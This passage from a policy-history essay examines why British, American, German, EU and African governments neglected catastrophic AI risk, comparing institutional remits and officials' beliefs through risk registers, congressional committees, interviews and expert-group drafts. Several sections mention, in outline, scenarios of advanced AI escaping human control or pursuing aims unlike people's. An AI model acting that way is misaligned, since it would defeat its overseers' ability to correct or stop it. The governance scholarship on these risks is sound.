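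This is better evidence for the location explanation than a topic's absence from a strategy. These ministries belonged to one government and faced the same technology in the same two years, yet what they said about it varied largely with their jobs. But journalists may have produced part of the pattern, because a reporter writing about hospitals calls the health ministry. The newspaper sample was also small, and ministries made only some of the 578 statements. A minister may also have wanted the health portfolio because she already cared about health, in which case her interests explain both the job and her statements.

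The division was partly deliberate. The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had chosen to handle digital issues through each ministry's existing responsibilities. The Greens and the liberal Free Democrats, then in opposition, wanted a digital ministry to coordinate the work, but when they entered government with the Social Democrats in 2021, their coalition agreement did not provide for one. With responsibilities divided this way, a danger that belongs to no ministry's field can easily end up in what Downs called no-man's-land.

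In parliament, too, all the parties connected AI with technology and commerce. Most opposition parties added subjects on which they already had a reputation, the selective emphasis that Petrocik expected of American candidates. The Greens talked about the environment and transport, the Left about social welfare and civil rights, and the far-right Alternative for Germany about crime. Members of the governing parties stressed education and commerce, as the strategy did.

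Companies and business associations were more active in the consultation than citizens' groups. Businesses and scientists connected AI mainly with technology and commerce. Lemke and colleagues found little open conflict between business and citizens' groups, which mostly talked past each other. Taken together, the 817 submissions gave a detailed picture of what industry and researchers wanted.

The study cannot show whether anyone raised catastrophic risk, because Lemke and colleagues used a standard list of policy fields that political scientists apply to every subject. A warning about loss of control would probably have gone under technology, along with research grants. What a government emphasises at home is also not a reliable guide to what it will do. Lemke and colleagues cite research showing that Germany, whose own debate was mostly about innovation, helped steer the European Union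 towards regulating AI according to its risks.

### Similar stories in different capitals

Studies that compare countries find the economic emphasis almost everywhere, usually alongside some concern about harm. *Talking AI into Being*, published by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach in 2021, compares the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments followed nearly the same steps in their arguments. They presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, placed it in a proud national history of science, pointed to rivals who might get ahead, and offered their own leadership as the answer. Their visions of the future differed considerably, in line with their politics and economies.

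The belief that AI is inevitable may matter more for catastrophic risk than the talk of growth. An official who thinks AI will arrive whatever the government does can still prepare for accidents, but has little reason to consider slowing the technology down. Competition further discourages slowing down, because any country that held back would seem to be giving others the advantage. Officials in any department could have held these beliefs.

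In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2020), Inga Ulnicane and four colleagues analysed 49 AI policy documents from governments and other organisations and found a more worried tone. Many of the writers thought that a few large companies had too much control over AI and paid too little attention to society's needs. They wanted the state to promote AI while also reducing its risks and involving the public. Ulnicane and her colleagues objected that the documents were vague about familiar difficulties, such as how to stop powerful interests from capturing the process. Officials were evidently able to criticise the industry they were promoting. They worried mostly about social harms, and extinction was a marginal concern.

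Similar remits could have produced these similarities between countries, but so could officials' habit of reading one another's strategies.

### African strategies, written later

In 2026 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Many African governments began making AI policy several years after Washington and London, when warnings about extreme risks were far better known. If officials favoured economics in 2016 mainly because they had heard too little about the dangers, later strategies should give them more weight.

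*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) looked at 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union. Iluobe and Selvan read each text in full and graded it by hand, because there were too few texts for automated methods. They gave all fourteen strategies the top grade for emphasis on development. Nigeria linked AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda hoped to become the continent's AI hub.

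Attention to safety varied much more. The strategies of Nigeria and Morocco received a high grade for it, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania received a low one. The other six fell in between. Even the more concerned governments wrote mainly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about what they call structural risks, which include extreme concentrations of power and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

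So the economic frame persisted even when warnings were no longer scarce. This suggests that ignorance alone wasn't the cause, but it doesn't show that remits were responsible. African countries mostly use advanced AI built by companies elsewhere, and a government in Dakar or Lusaka might take the danger seriously and still conclude that it could do almost nothing about it. Governments short of money for electricity and clinics also have a stronger case than Britain had for putting development first. Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarcity explains part of the pattern. They add that near-term harms have identifiable victims and suit existing regulators, much as crashes suited the American road-safety agency.

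The grades are two people's judgements of public statements, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out. The grades also depend on which texts are judged. Ethiopia's strategy earned a medium-to-high grade for safety, but speeches by its leaders, including the prime minister, earned a low one.

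## What remits and procedures allowed officials to take up

National AI strategies came from the offices that already held AI policy, so they are weak evidence of how the rest of a government prepared for disasters. Britain had a separate procedure for this, in which officials every two years listed the emergencies that might strike the country and made a department responsible for planning for each one. Its rules applied equally to officials who feared advanced AI and those who had never thought about it, so they are better evidence of the effect of institutional location than a strategy's choice of topics.

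The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's classified list of risks. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, describes how officials made it. The Lords had set up the committee during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the government let its members read one version of the assessment. The 2019 assessment contained about 130 risks. Officials also published a shorter public edition, HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), which sorted the risks into 38 groups.

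### From a worry to an entry

Departments began by scanning for risks within their own policy portfolios. The environment department, for example, looked for environmental risks. The business and digital departments were responsible for AI and ran the Office for AI together. Both had some experience of emergencies. The business department planned for power cuts and severe space weather, and the digital department led the government's work on disinformation. Their remits therefore didn't prevent them from putting forward a disaster risk. But the officials who planned for power cuts worked in different teams from those who promoted AI, so the division between teams within a ministry may have mattered more than the division between ministries.

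The department that owned a risk then wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it judged to fall between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. It consulted its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. For AI, it would probably have consulted many of the companies and researchers who had advised on the growth strategy.

A "reasonable" scenario could mean one that was manageable as well as plausible. *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent to the Lords committee in February 2021, drew on interviews with twelve civil servants. Hilton wrote that departments seemed to choose scenarios partly by what the government could be expected to handle. He quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who had told MPs that planners thought a bird flu that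 killed 60 per cent of the people it infected was "almost unpreparable for" and used the Spanish flu of 1918 instead. By that standard, an AI system that nobody can switch off would make a poor scenario. An official who left it out for this reason would be acting on a belief that nothing could be done, but the procedure encouraged that belief.

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office ran the process. It had independent experts challenge each scenario and acted as a referee between departments, which then scored their own risks. Departments estimated the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, officials weighed the attackers' intentions and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. Neither method suited loss of control of AI, because it had no track record and might involve no attacker.

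Catastrophic misuse suited the second method much better. The 2020 register had entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks of three sizes. If an AI system had been able to help terrorists design a pathogen, officials could have raised their estimate of the terrorists' capability without creating a new entry. Misuse, one half of catastrophic AI risk, therefore had a place in the British system, although the register did not connect it with AI.

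Officials scored impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven kinds of harm and combined the scores into one figure. The top band for deaths began at about 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would have received the same score for deaths as one that killed everybody in Britain. Hilton calculated that the pandemic would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued past 5. Even an official who got loss of control onto the list would have struggled to show that it was worse than the other dangers there.

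After the government's chief scientific adviser, senior security officials and ministers had approved the assessment, each risk went to a lead government department, which had to plan for it and whose secretary of state was accountable for the plan. The Secretariat could not formally audit these plans or force departments to cooperate. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, called its approach "carrot rather than stick", and several witnesses told the Lords committee that this was too weak. An entry on AI would therefore have made a department responsible for the risk, but if that department, such as the business department, had produced a thin plan, officials at the centre could not have required a better one.

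### Two separate obstacles

Under this procedure, no department had a clear reason to nominate loss of control of AI, because of which department was responsible for AI policy. Loss of control was also very unlikely to happen within the period the procedure covered, an obstacle that would have remained whichever department was responsible.

The first obstacle could have been overcome. According to HM Government, officials chose risks for the 2019 assessment by consulting experts across departments, universities and industry, so the idea could have come from outside the two ministries responsible for AI. But connections across government were poor. In June 2021 the prime minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office, whose tasks included scanning for emerging technologies. The Lords committee reported that the government had no plans to use the office's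 findings in the risk assessment, even though another team in the same department was running the assessment.

The second obstacle applied to every department. Officials included a risk only if it could plausibly occur within two years, and then estimated how likely it was in the next year. If the prime minister had made the Cabinet Office's emergency planners responsible for AI in 2018, they would have had to apply the same test. Few of the people who worried about losing control of AI expected that to happen by 2020.

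An official could consider AI one of the greatest dangers of the century and still agree that it did not belong in the assessment. Hilton reported that the assessment left out anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. Suppose the official thought there was a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within a century. Spread evenly over the hundred years, that would be 1 in 2,000 a year, fifty times the threshold. But an official who expected the danger to come from machines that nobody had yet built would put nearly all of the 5 per cent in later decades, and the chance for the coming year might well fall below 1 in 100,000.

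Hargreaves defended the two-year limit on the grounds that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period and would be less certain about a longer one. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, disagreed. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told the Lords. According to Hilton, officials had looked five years ahead until 2019, when they shortened the period and dropped much of the longer-term thinking. Nothing suggests that they had AI in mind, so the change illustrates how a rule can exclude a danger without anyone deciding to exclude it. But the 2017 register, from the years of the longer outlook, had no entry for AI either, so keeping that outlook would probably not have been enough to get AI included.

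The limit also did not exclude every danger that builds slowly. The 2020 register described antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections, as a long-term trend, but also scored it as a risk. Resistant infections were already killing at least 700,000 people a year worldwide. A slow danger could be scored as a risk if it had begun to do visible harm, but loss of control of AI had not yet done any.

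The table compares loss of control with three other dangers.

| Danger | Department with a clear reason to raise it | Could do harm within two years? | Treatment in the national register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Digital | Yes | New entry in 2020 |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Health | Yes | First scored in 2020 |
| Volcanic ash from Iceland | Transport | Yes | Missing until 2012 |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | None | Very unlikely | No entry by the end of 2022 |

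Officials also missed the risk from volcanic ash, which faced neither obstacle. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, 300 airports in twelve countries closed. John Beddington, then the chief scientific adviser, later said that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". Yet historians and geologists knew of a huge Icelandic eruption in the 1780s. Officials added ash to the list only after a second eruption in 2011. They may have missed AI for the same reason, which is that they thought mainly about disasters they could remember. If so, the two obstacles made little difference.

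Emergency planners seem less suited to handling AI policy than they did in theory, because the list of dangers they worked from nearly excluded any not expected for decades. Giving them responsibility for AI would have removed only the first obstacle.

### What the 2020 register had on AI

The 2020 register mentioned AI in a short passage on long-term trends. Officials wrote that AI and quantum technologies would change how the economy functions and how people work. They expected much of this change to be beneficial and referred readers to the government's technology innovation strategy. They did not score any of the trends for likelihood or impact.

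The Cabinet Office's emergency team produced the register, but a business ministry might have written the same passage. This counts somewhat against the location explanation, since an office that dealt with disasters every day also described AI as a matter of work and the economy. But departments supplied much of the register's text, so the wording may have come from the ministries responsible for AI policy. The classified assessment may also have contained more on the subject. Members of the Lords committee read a version of it but did not discuss its contents in their report.

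### Four witnesses on technology

On 13 January 2021, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning questioned four witnesses about risks from technology (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Early on, it asked which urgent technological risks the national assessment had failed to cover properly. None of the witnesses proposed an entry for loss of control of AI, although this was an obvious opportunity to do so.

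Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, argued against giving AI an entry of its own because he thought it was a general technology, like steam power, and "not one single, distinct risk". A committee studying the steam engine 200 years earlier might have worried about exploding boilers and missed industrial warfare and the growth of cities. He wanted officials to list outcomes to avoid, such as the collapse of essential infrastructure, and ask every department how AI and other technologies might contribute to them. He accepted that assigning each risk to one department helped accountability, but feared that it kept departments from seeing how risks were connected.

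Cave's proposal would have eased the problem of separate portfolios, since a worried official in any department could have contributed. But it might have left loss of control with even less attention. If every department has to consider how AI could damage its own field, each may deal with only a small part of the danger, just as American agencies each dealt with a small part of the White House's broad ethical aims.

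Simon Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, spent most of his time on the assessment's method. He complained that it covered only the immediate future, treated risks as sudden events and gave much more attention to attacks than to failures that spread through whole systems. He and his colleagues had also found that when the Ministry of Defence bought new technologies, it assessed their risks only under current conditions, although it might use them for another thirty years. This is further evidence that moving AI to a security department would not by itself have led to longer-term thinking.

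The only direct mention of existential risk from AI came from John Thornhill, the innovation editor of the *Financial Times*. He mentioned it to show how far experts disagreed, with Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other. An official who consulted both would have had no agreed estimate to put in a risk assessment. Thornhill was more concerned about cyberattacks and about disinformation from programs such as GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI had released the year before.

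The fourth witness, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce, described how her company checked that AI systems used in making and maintaining jet engines kept behaving as expected. She thought public discussion had focused on fairness and needed to cover safety soon.

Loss of control hardly came up, though not out of ignorance. One member of the committee, Lord Rees, had helped to found Beard's centre, and another, Lord Browne, was a visiting researcher there. When Rees asked about AI, he wanted to know whether it would help hackers more than defenders. Perhaps the witnesses thought that changing the procedure would do more good than arguing for one entry, or worried about seeming alarmist. Officials who followed the session would have heard many criticisms of how they assessed risks but no request to plan for loss of control.

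The committee proposed assessing most risks over five years, with an additional 15-year assessment for those that were slow to develop or unlikely. It also wanted an independent office to audit departments' plans. Ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022). That December, the UK Government said in its Resilience Framework that it had updated the assessment with a new method that covered a longer period and included chronic risks. In January 2023, a minister acknowledged that the main focus was still the next five years (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted chronic catastrophic risks to be assessed over 15 to 25 years and AI to get more attention. The 2023 register then listed AI among the chronic risks.

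### Committees in the United States Congress

The practice of assigning bills to committees by subject also shaped what American legislators could do. Any member of Congress may introduce a bill, but the parliamentarian then refers it to a committee, where most bills die without a vote. Sponsors who sit on that committee can press its chair for a hearing and offer amendments, while other sponsors have to ask someone else to do so. Any member could therefore write a bill on catastrophic AI risk, but its chances of passing depended heavily on which committee received it.

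In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King explained how congressional committees acquire new subjects. The written rules of the House and Senate list what each committee covers, but Congress seldom rewrites them, so they lag behind new technology. Committees instead gain ground through precedent, much as judges build up common law. A member who wants a new subject for a committee writes a bill that resembles the committee's existing work, and the committee holds hearings to show its expertise. Once the parliamentarian has sent one such bill to the committee, similar bills tend to go there too, so the first bills on a subject can matter beyond their contents.

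Early American laws on AI fit this account. The House science committee, which oversees civilian research agencies, developed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, mainly to coordinate federal research. Congress had already created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the annual defence bill, which the armed services committees write. Neither law made anyone responsible for preventing a loss of control over AI.

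Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist, saw the effect of committee boundaries while advising Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) recounts working on a bill for a campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. The bill belonged with the Senate's commerce committee because the Department of Commerce would have run the campaign, but Kelly, a Democrat, was not a member. His office looked for a Republican to lead the bill with him, ideally one on the committee, and one of the replies was "Sorry, you're not on Commerce."

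Other offices had different objections. One was busy with another AI topic, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Kelly eventually found a partner in Mike Rounds, who was not on the commerce committee either, and they introduced the bill in July 2024. It did not pass, but it was reintroduced in May 2025, merged with a similar bill by Todd Young and Brian Schatz, who both sat on the committee and were now the lead sponsors. The new version had no national strategy and provided no money, and in July the committee had still not acted on it.

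Wagstaff's bill came after this period and had nothing to do with catastrophe, but the referral rules worked in much the same way before 2022. If committee membership could cause trouble for a cheap, bipartisan proposal, it would probably have caused more for a bill to restrain AI developers. Her account does not show how much the committee mattered compared with money or competing priorities, because every objection she listed came up during the same search.

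Members could also write a bill so that the rules sent it to a friendlier committee. In June 2022 the senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. They were the senior Republican and the chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, which deals with emergencies. Their bill covered preparation for disasters in general, from pandemics to supervolcanoes, and included accidental and deliberate threats from emerging technologies, a phrase broad enough to cover AI. Congress passed a version that December as part of the annual defence act, requiring the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks, with estimates for the next thirty years.

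This law came from a committee concerned with emergencies rather than science or commerce, which fits the location explanation. But the committee had dealt with emergencies throughout the previous six years without producing such a law. Its remit made the law easier to write, but the law also needed two senators who wanted it.

### Rules that officials could change

In Britain, too, the procedures show what was difficult for officials, not what they wanted. Someone in the Office for AI who feared losing control of AI could have asked the Secretariat for a new entry, or asked ministers to give the subject to another department. Officials had added volcanic ash after the eruptions and disinformation after people burned mobile-phone masts, and by the end of 2022 they had replaced much of the method. These changes mostly followed visible damage or outside criticism, so a request based only on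 a forecast would have been harder to get approved, but no rule forbade it.

Ministers could also take up risks outside the list, as they did with their promise on catastrophic risks in the 2021 AI strategy. Outsiders could urge them to do so. In 2022 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* warned that human-level AI could have globally catastrophic consequences if its aims did not match people's.

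It would help to know whether any official asked for an entry on loss of control before 2022, and what answer they received. If nobody asked, the published procedure does not show whether this was because nobody was worried or because worried officials knew about the two-year rule and did not bother.

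## What officials said about their own reasoning

The rules for assessing risks and the boundaries between committees made some things hard for officials, but they don't show what officials thought of the danger. Some of the people who made AI policy, or advised on it, described their reasoning in confidential interviews, official reports and the press. But officials who did nothing may prefer to blame the system, and those who had already decided to do nothing could usually find an expert who agreed.

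### Sixteen interviews

From late 2019 into 2020, Nathan and Hyams of the University of Warwick interviewed 16 people who worked in AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil-society groups. Not all of them dealt with catastrophes. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered dangers from technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what stood in the way of doing better. The researchers had no hypothesis to test. They labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

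One theme in the interviews was "scepticism", meaning doubt about existing safeguards. An author of AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a large international crisis involving AI. A United Nations official who worked on health security said in early 2020 that if a crisis came the next day, it would already be too late. Several interviewees expected governments to improve their safeguards only after a disaster. A senior adviser said in late 2019 that Americans had changed how they thought about threats only after the attacks of September 2001, and feared that the same would happen with pandemics.

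Many of the explanations concerned incentives. An official with experience of international bodies said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization had little reason to look for risks and were busy responding to instructions from member states, 24-hour news and rival agencies that might win a bigger budget. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public-health agencies struggled to get steady funding from year to year. Neither questioned whether the dangers were real, so their testimony supports the location explanation. A former government researcher gave a reason that would apply in any office, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs who have time only for the next task.

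The health-security official also blamed turf battles, which would defeat any new system, however well designed. Nathan and Hyams found this distrust of grand designs mostly among people working on specific problems. These people also tended to turn quickly from a threat to how they could extend existing practices to address it. One person in British research policy, asked whether COVID-19 had changed their answer about future threats, talked mostly about the merits of a small, flexible unit with links to central government. That may well have been good advice, but officials who habitually look for the next step will spend little time on a danger for which nobody has suggested one.

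Language was another obstacle. The health-security official said that when a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", a word with no standard meaning in budgeting, the treasury asks what the return on the investment will be. Another interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Someone who had left government for a campaigning organisation hoped that in three to five years they would be able to raise the subject with a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". This evidence fits both explanations, because a worried official who keeps quiet for fear of ridicule does so because of what colleagues believe, or what the official thinks they believe.

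One interviewee, whose job was to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take certain catastrophic risks more seriously, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. As a result, a significant amount of money would go to research on related ethical questions. The interviewee said the member of Congress neither cared about the issues nor understood them. This favours the belief explanation, because one well-placed person had to change their mind but no remit had to change. However, the story comes from the person who did the persuading, and research grants fit almost any remit.

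Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles into three levels, which they took from a study of climate policy.

| Level | Obstacles that interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Individual | None that was new |
| Organisational | Short-term incentives, unfamiliar language, policy inertia, topics pushed to the margin |
| Societal | Economic and strategic competition |

They suggested that part of the trouble with global catastrophic risk is that the subject "simply falls between the cracks". Politicians and officials have too little time and attention, so it gets neglected almost by accident. If so, governments could fix that part fairly easily with some mechanism to keep the subject on the agenda, and they wouldn't have to confront anybody powerful. Competition between countries and the pressure of elections would be much harder to deal with. The suggestion resembles Downs's no-man's-land between bureaus,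 and is about as close as any of the testimony comes to the location explanation. But if accident were the whole cause, catastrophic risks should sometimes have received attention by chance. Something else must have caused such regular neglect, and disbelief could be part of it.

The empty row for individuals is weak evidence against the belief explanation. An official who thinks loss of control of AI is a fantasy does not see that opinion as an obstacle to good policy, and so will not mention it when asked about obstacles. The question makes sense only to people who already think there is something to prevent. The empty row also means only that interviewees identified nothing new at this level, and earlier research had already described psychological biases about unlikely disasters.

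The sample also limits the study. Nathan and Hyams started with people they trusted and relevant organisations, then asked interviewees to suggest others. People who agree to talk to researchers about global catastrophe probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Nathan and Hyams did not aim to generalise from 16 people. The most vivid remarks about turf and incentives came from people in health and international organisations, and only a few of the quoted remarks were about AI. Theoretical work had persuaded one interviewee to alert decision-makers to the dangers of artificial general intelligence, but Nathan and Hyams did not report how the decision-makers responded.

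These people had less reason to excuse themselves by blaming structures than a minister in front of a parliamentary committee would, because Nathan and Hyams did not publish their names. Most also described ways in which they had improved things or could do so, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to prove that nobody could have helped.

### A committee that considered superintelligence

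American officials recorded their disbelief much more clearly. The 2016 report of the National Science and Technology Council, which drew on agencies across the government, devoted about a page to machines more intelligent than people. That page is the best evidence from the period for the belief explanation, because in it officials directly considered loss of control and gave reasons for setting it aside.

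The officials began by distinguishing narrow AI, which does particular jobs such as translation, from general AI. They saw a "broad chasm" between the two, and decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little progress. Private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away, and the council's technology committee concurred. The officials then described how an intelligent system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until people lost control of their future "at best" and became extinct "at worst". They thought it far from certain that such explosive growth in intelligence was possible.

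In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. A footnote in the report gives a wider range of expert opinion, from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. The officials responded to this disagreement by noting that AI researchers had often been too optimistic. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. That history was a fair reason to doubt the early dates, but not much of a reason to leave out any plan in case they were right.

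The report gives a better argument for leaving it out. The officials said the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities. If that is right, the likelihood of a catastrophe hardly affects what the government should do now, and even someone convinced of the danger could accept the conclusion.

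The officials' argument holds only if the government had no useful precautions to take beyond those already worth taking for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small planning office costs $10 million and would avert $10 billion of losses if the fears proved justified. The office is worth having if the probability that they are justified exceeds 1 in 1,000. Many people who thought general AI was decades away would have put the probability higher. If no office could avert any losses, the probability would not matter and the officials would be right. In 2016 they had some grounds for believing that no office could, since even specialists had few proposals apart from research. The subcommittee was to watch for technical milestones, which might have warned the government that its forecast was wrong, but the officials did not say what anyone should do when one was reached.

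So the council's reasoning combined two beliefs from the belief explanation, that the danger was remote and that there was little distinctive to do about it. This reasoning covered only half of catastrophic AI risk. Elsewhere in the report, officials discussed AI in weapons and cyberattacks, and did not dismiss either as speculation.

The location explanation has some support in this case. The council had a standing committee on homeland and national security, but the technology committee assessed superintelligence. The expert consensus that officials cited also came from the "private-sector" community, which included the companies selling AI. A body with different contacts might have reported more disagreement. But the officials also attributed some of the public fear to influential industry leaders, so listening to business would not have produced only reassurance.

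### The president and his advisers

Obama gave his own view in an interview that *Wired* published online on 12 October 2016, the date on Holdren and Smith's letter. Crosbie reported in *Obama Reassures USA* that the president contrasted specialised AI with the general AI in films, where computers decide that people are not very useful. His impression, "based on talking to my top science advisers", was that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". He thought it worth imagining anyway, because it raised questions about choice and free will that also applied to existing systems. He also said he had told his national security team to worry more, for now, about hostile groups breaking into computer systems than about machines taking over the world.

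That instruction matters for the location explanation, according to which AI would have fared differently in an office concerned with threats. In 2016 the president had already told the officials most concerned with threats to put a danger from AI other than loss of control first. If he had moved AI policy to the National Security Council that autumn, its staff would have started with the same instruction.

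Obama's statement in the interview and the council's in the report should count as roughly one piece of evidence, because Obama and the council relied on some of the same people. The other guest in the interview was Joi Ito, who directed a technology laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT News reported that Ito praised the president's team and that it included Smith and Ed Felten, a computer scientist. Smith had signed the letter at the front of the report, and Felten was co-chair of the subcommittee that wrote it. The statements also show how the science office's opinion could spread. The office was responsible for AI policy, so its staff told the president what to think about AI, and he passed their view on to other offices.

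Officials might also have said less than they believed. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) objects to a passage that likened the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suspected that the very capable people in the science office knew this was too modest and wrote it to avoid alarming the public. If he was right, the report is a poor guide to what officials privately thought. But he offered this only as a suspicion, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, which includes a page on human extinction. Nobody had obliged officials to write that page, and they could have left it out if their main aim was to keep the public calm.

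The officials may have decided in advance to promote AI and quoted experts to defend the decision. They certainly wanted to promote it, and wrote that it would contribute to economic growth. But officials who picked experts for this purpose would have a reason to leave out those who disagreed, and these officials included the 2030 date. It would be more useful to know whether AI researchers generally shared the experts' view, which surveys could show.

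### How longer-term concerns became a footnote in Brussels

The European Commission's account of its reasoning comes mostly from outside advisers. In June 2018 the Commission set up a high-level expert group on AI, with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The group's coordinator described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Members disagreed about whether the guidelines should mention dangers from far more advanced systems, and successive drafts show how that argument went.

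A leaked early draft of ethics guidelines by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed "Red Lines". According to the law firm Freshfields, these were uses of AI that should not happen on European territory. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, replaced them with "critical concerns". The group's members admitted that they did not agree on how far these were cause for concern, and asked the public for comments. According to another law firm, Faegre Drinker, four of the concerns were about identifying people without their consent, AI systems that conceal what they are, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns", with three examples: conscious machines, machines that are moral agents, and a general AI that keeps improving itself without supervision.

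The Commission released the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. They kept a few general sentences on longer-term concerns, but the examples had moved to a footnote. The group wrote there that some members thought superintelligence and artificial consciousness might be among such concerns, and that many others considered this unrealistic. In *No red lines*, the German journalists Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed several members, wrote that the section had disappeared completely apart from that footnote.

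Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, complained more publicly than any other member. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. Within days of the guidelines' release, Metzinger attacked them in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, charging that industry encourages debates about ethics to delay laws. Klöver and Fanta's figures give this charge some support. Twenty-three of the 52 members came from companies and another three from business lobbies, while only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer groups, also said that members from industry had played down risks and pressed to remove the term "red lines".

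Industry's influence explains what happened to the red lines better than what happened to the longer-term concerns. Klöver and Fanta reported that the strongest resistance to including those concerns came from two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had both threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed in. The article does not include either academic's own explanation. Floridi had recently been due to join an ethics board at Google, but the journalists did not present this as his motive. The footnote suggests a simpler reason, that many members thought the scenarios were unrealistic. This would explain the outcome without lobbying, and it supports the belief explanation.

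Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he thought the group should not ignore them. He and his opponents may therefore have disagreed less about the probability than about how small a probability deserves a place in official guidelines. The draft made agreement harder by combining self-improving AI with conscious machines. A member who thought talk of machine consciousness was absurd had a reason to reject the whole passage, including the part about loss of control.

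Metzinger lost the argument, and his grievance may have biased his account, but he also said things that did not help his case. He called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, although they were "a compromise of which I am not proud", and he conceded that the dangers were remote. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, confirmed part of his account. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment. Because he was on the same side, he cannot confirm what their opponents were thinking.

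The Commission's choice of department also influenced the group's work. Its digital department handled the group's correspondence, and the Commission chose members suited to writing guidelines that companies might follow. A group of nuclear inspectors and epidemiologists would have been less likely to treat a very unlikely disaster as out of place. But it would have been an odd choice to advise on facial recognition, one of the subjects on which the Commission needed advice.

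### A British sentence and what came of it

In September 2021 the UK government published the opposite opinion in its AI strategy, writing that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a general AI whose aims differ from people's. Earlier in the document, it accepted that general AI might seem like science fiction, but wrote that worry about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". In support it linked to a November 2016 article in which Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe disputed the idea that experts were not worried. The article had appeared three weeks after the American report, which had cited experts in support of the opposite conclusion.

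The strategy does not name who wrote the sentence, so its origin has to be inferred from the events around it. Several people with access to government had been pressing the subject that year. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed new units inside government, including one to fund research on risks from AI and biology and another to make officials give more weight to the long term in spending decisions. *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report on extreme risks for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, appeared in June 2021. Ord had advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, and Angus Mercer, who ran the centre, had been a policy adviser in a secretary of state's office. Both knew how Whitehall worked and fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs.

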